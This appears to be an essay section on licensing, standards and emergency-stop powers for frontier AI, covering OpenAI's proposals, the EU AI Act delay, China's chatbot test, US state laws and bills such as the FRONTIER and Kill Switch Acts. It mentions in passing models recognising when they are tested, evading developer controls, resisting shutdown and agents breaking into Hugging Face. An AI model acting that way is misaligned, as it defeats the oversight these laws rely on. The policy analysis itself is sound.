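Russell and others conclude that development of the most capable systems must wait. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Russell described this as a demand for adequate safety measures. Under an ordinary licensing law, a system whose developers could not show it was safe would be refused a license, and he sees no reason to be more lenient with AI. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI accepts a narrower condition. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company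 as opposing fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely".

The evidence on testing supports Russell's premise, but his conclusion also requires researchers to learn something useful during the wait. Biologists did in 1974 because they kept experimenting with less dangerous material. AI researchers could study existing models during a ban on more capable ones, but OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next. A ban that lasts until scientists reach a consensus has no fixed test for when to end, so it could last much longer than the danger requires, or end under commercial pressure.

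Others would license against a provisional standard and revise it. In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits. It is uncertain whether OpenAI supports licensing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules and preferred action to "policy perfection". Two weeks later, however, OpenAI proposed international standards that it said were not intended as a system of licensing or approval, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή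 πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports.

Altman and Brockman would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next an average log-probability of L, then

perplexity = e^(−L)

so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A company can measure this cheaply and precisely. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values that OpenAI has published. The computation threshold has a similar blind spot, which let o1-mini fall below it.

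Some historical precedents support provisional standards. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed more than a dozen reactors under interim cooling criteria, and emergency cooling later worked in tests. The 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research are a better model, because they began strict and were loosened as evidence arrived. Limits on frontier AI that rise with confidence would follow the same pattern, if the first limit is low enough to restrict at least one developer.

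A third view is that standards written now would entrench errors. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies' thresholds are weaker than those of established safety engineering and could replace them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts may consult even voluntary standards when deciding whether a company was negligent. Courts can reject an industry's habits, as one did in 1932 when it faulted a tugboat owner for having no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. But a company that had met a published standard would be harder to sue.

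Developers can train an AI model on anything that resembles a published evaluation. This problem didn't arise with boilers, because a boiler can't adapt to the water test. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, the training that reduced rule-breaking also made models mention more explicitly that they were being tested. A standard built in January 2026 around METR's task set would have needed a new measure by the summer.

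These are good reasons to keep particular tests out of a statute and let an authority replace them quickly. They are weaker reasons to write no standard at all, because companies will keep applying their own in the meantime. Some requirements are also much less likely to go out of date. In early September OpenAI said that the field had no clear standard for reporting cases in which models departed from their intended goals, and within weeks it had published a framework and six reports. An authority could similarly require sealed training environments, tamper-proof records and outside attempts to break the containment, and inspectors could check all three. But the authority could not yet credibly estimate how often the model inside would fail. A licence for the general release of a model capable of causing a catastrophe would therefore depend on officials' judgment of evidence that comes mostly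 from the applicant.

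## Whether AI laws make operation wait for a standard

No American law yet requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Several states make developers publish safety plans, and the leading bills in Congress would let a model run unless officials stopped it as dangerous. China makes companies pass a written test before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the test mostly concerns what the chatbot says. The European Union wrote safety duties for risky uses of AI and then postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

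### Europe postpones the duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams, along with AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. As written, the Act also requires the provider to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements before selling it, though for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself.

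The Act states these requirements as broad goals and leaves the detail to "harmonised standards", which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write. Authorities presume that a provider who follows such a standard complies with the Act. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees fell well behind. The Act's main duties were due to start in August 2026.

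In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other aids to compliance were available. Providers would then have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in products. The duties would have started by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, even without standards. The European Parliament and the member states kept these final dates but dropped the link to the standards. Their amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the first of the original deadlines. It postponed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for products.

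Late standards were the main official reason for the delay, but they don't fully explain it. Many governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to make digital rules cheaper for business. The Act also didn't strictly depend on the standards, since a provider could comply with the broad requirements directly, and the Commission had the power to write its own specifications if the committees were late.

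Companies still had a reasonable complaint, because without standards they would have had to guess what the requirements meant and perhaps redo the work later, as the builders of American reactors did in the 1970s. This is a good argument against enforcing unclear duties, but the EU could also have addressed the complaint by keeping new high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready. Instead, it let companies keep selling them. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems sold before the duties begin, unless their design is later changed significantly, so delaying the duties exempts more systems.

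Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which lawmakers did not postpone. Since August 2025, the developer of a very large model has had to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its most serious risks, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model or order its recall.

### China's written test

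Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. The company assesses itself against the government's criteria and files the results, local officials run their own tests, and the Cyberspace Administration of China registers the services that pass. It had registered 346 by the end of March 2025.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets the pass marks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the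 model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse. In a third, it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to answer. People also check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable.

This is a performance standard with numbers in it, which no Western country has for a general-purpose model. The third test is a sensible addition, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the second. But the pass marks suit embarrassing answers much better than catastrophic ones. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tries 20 wordings succeeds with probability

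1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. It gives no test for these abilities, so a company can pass without showing whether its models have them. The requirement also applies only to services for the public, not to training or a company's internal use.

Even in China, regulators approved the first chatbots before the detailed standard was finished. Baidu and several other companies opened theirs to the public at the end of August 2023, about six months before the standard's pass marks were final.

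### Disclosure in three American states

California passed the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes it as closely following California's law. Illinois lawmakers sent a third, SB 315, to their governor on 26 June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

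The California, New York and Illinois laws all make large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, as Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* calls the Illinois law the first to require third-party audits.

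None of the three states approves models. The developer writes the standard, and California then requires the developer to follow it. A company with a lax framework can therefore comply with the law more easily than one with a strict framework that it sometimes breaks. Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies, and an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough.

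New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments Hochul negotiated removed this clause. The clause would have set a goal-based standard without requiring a licence. Developers would have judged whether their own models met it, though a court might later have disagreed.

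OpenAI supports using the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules designed around the largest models also affect the small firms that build on them. The laws put the duties on large developers, so the effect on start-ups would be indirect, such as higher prices or stricter terms of use.

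### What Washington can already do

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on steps such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has described this approach as "self-policing".

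A voluntary accord is quick to arrange and easy to change, which is useful while nobody knows which tests work. But a company can leave when compliance becomes expensive. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They argued that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow, and that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits.

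Officials can also act without a voluntary agreement. In June, the government used export controls, which regulate what foreigners may receive, and Anthropic had to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Export-control law contains no test of whether a model is safe for the public.

### The FRONTIER Act

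The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and have it audited. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

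The licence in the bill is for the verification organisation. An applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Congress would thus leave the unsolved problem of how to test a model to private evaluators, and the Under Secretary would judge their answers. An evaluator would lose its licence if progress in AI made its methods obsolete. It would also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it could show that it had found the fault and that the developer had ignored its advice.

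The threat of losing their licence would have to be the main incentive for evaluators to be careful. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But this much protection removes a strong reason to be careful.

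The evaluators would check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose that a model should bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

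so the model passes. A reactor with a 1% chance of such a disaster would have no hope of a licence, whatever its benefits. The bill's test does answer Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle, since it counts what people lose if a useful model never arrives. It takes no account of who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, and an evaluator would have to estimate a probability that nobody can yet calculate.

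Models would keep running while officials wrote the rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and existing large developers would have a year from enactment to publish theirs. If the length of the tasks models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will be eight times as long by then.

### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover unreleased models, which a release licence would not. By default, the order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

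The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The definition in California law, which Counsel Stack reprints, uses the same figures. Because the threshold applies to each incident separately, ten incidents that each killed 40 people would not meet it.

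The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to decide within the 45 days. This is because the Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional one is in force, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

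The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. This is a real power, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licence would put it on the developer, so a model can run even when nobody can tell whether it is safe.

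The word "imminent" narrows the power further. In the earlier massacre example, the model posed a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the limit derived from British policy, but the Secretary would have trouble calling that risk imminent. A licensing authority could refuse the model because the risk was too high, even if no harm was imminent.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes a similar criticism. Developers would have to report four kinds of safety incident, three of which need not involve any harm, such as a model getting out of its developer's control. Officials would therefore learn about many warning signs, but could stop a model only when they expected a very large disaster. The reports would still be useful for writing a stricter standard later, as accident records were for boilers.

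The bill would also be the only basis for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from sudden orders with no published grounds, though the government could presumably still use export controls for other reasons.

### Other proposals for an emergency stop

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
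|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above similar limits | Pitched privately to lawmakers |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | Unsafe model | Talks stalled in September without a published text |
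| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | In a House committee |

Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico reported that company representatives had been showing it to lawmakers. The draft's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. A judge would be more independent than a cabinet secretary, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade the judge before a model was suspended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model is suspended before the case is argued. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

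The Senate draft would let the government block releases and would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) names the negotiators as the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

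The AI Kill Switch Act has the simplest technical requirement. A developer would have to keep the ability to shut its system down, which an inspector could test much as a boiler inspector tests a boiler with water pressure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

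The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only systems a company offers to others. It probably would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, it leaves a gap. Lawmakers could close it by covering any test in which a model reaches computers outside the developer's control.

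### Review before release

A few bills would delay a model's release while the government examined it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with the voluntary commitments companies had made until then.

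The bill makes release conditional on taking part in the programme but sets no minimum test result for a model. This requirement is easier to write than a full safety standard, and it would give officials test results they now get only by agreement. It would not by itself give them grounds to refuse release to a model that did badly.

Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord. The access period is about three times as long as METR had for its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.5 times the voluntary period in Trump's order. That should be enough time to run the existing tests properly, but it wouldn't solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

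Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a third version, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing and verification of models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the plans the next Congress may consider. The institute mainly develops measurements and standards, so it might be better placed than a new board to improve the tests.

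### A pause until the rules exist

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in both houses in September, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Superintelligence would remain illegal after that. A company that broke the law would face dissolution, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

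The sponsors argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, that the companies admit they do not fully understand or control what they are building. Sanders's office also quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. This claim overlooks OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release in 2026, but those episodes still support the sponsors' broader point because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart.

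The definition of superintelligence might extend a permanent ban meant for future systems to current products. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that description. Crowell & Moring describe narrower criteria in the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. A court or an agency would have to decide how the broad description and the narrower criteria fit together.

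Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The NRC took seven years to produce Part 53, and OSHA needed nine to establish a legally sound benzene limit. Both were established agencies, while a new AI agency would first have to hire its staff. But provisional rules can come much faster, as the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did.

A pause would at least give companies a strong reason to want a working agency, because every month of delay under the Sanders and Casar bill would cost them money. A slow or underfunded agency would cost them little under the FRONTIER Act. With a pause, they would probably lobby for a quick standard as well as a good one, as chemical companies have done since the EPA lost the power to approve new substances by taking no action.

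Opponents worry most about losing ground to other countries. Trump considers the industry vital to global competition and to the American stock market, and has resisted anything that might slow it. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause could begin before any were reached, so foreign developers could keep working. The pause might still reduce total risk, since fewer companies would be working at the frontier, and American companies have had several of the known accidents.

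Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs more capable successors, until federal safeguards were in place. The bill would not affect most current uses, but officials would need a test for an ability that develops gradually, and developers already use models for much of their research.

### Federal rules and state laws

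The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, external audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, protections for children and rules on the use of AI. Trahan's office says the clause targets closely related state laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

Technology companies want a single rulebook because complying with fifty is expensive. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.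 The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and replacing only the three frontier laws would save far less because they are nearly identical and apply to a handful of companies.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override in an earlier draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum into a maximum, ArcaMax reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the FRONTIER Act as the strongest federal proposal so far, but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. This seems a modest request, because if the override took effect on enactment, developers might have no enforceable duty to publish a framework for up to a year.

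On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### After the November elections

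Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They still need Republican votes for most laws. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they need four Republicans there. If Trump vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him, and with every member voting the Democrats would be short by

290 − 259 = 31 votes in the House

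67 − 56 = 11 votes in the Senate

Any law that passes is therefore likely to be one that many Republicans can accept. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, which would give officials power to stop models, both have sponsors from each party. The bills that would make development wait for a standard have less bipartisan support, and Trump would almost certainly veto them.

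Some sponsors don't want to wait for the new Congress, which meets on 3 January. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership that month, wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch bill before then. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte hopes to get a bill from the summer through the House while Republicans still control it. That bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the minimum Sexton thought it would need to review models before release.

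In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. But in early December, AP found no clear agreement among lawmakers on what a final bill should include or whether federal rules should replace state ones. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory incident reporting. Congress could require incident reports almost immediately, but safety standards would depend on tests that are not yet reliable.
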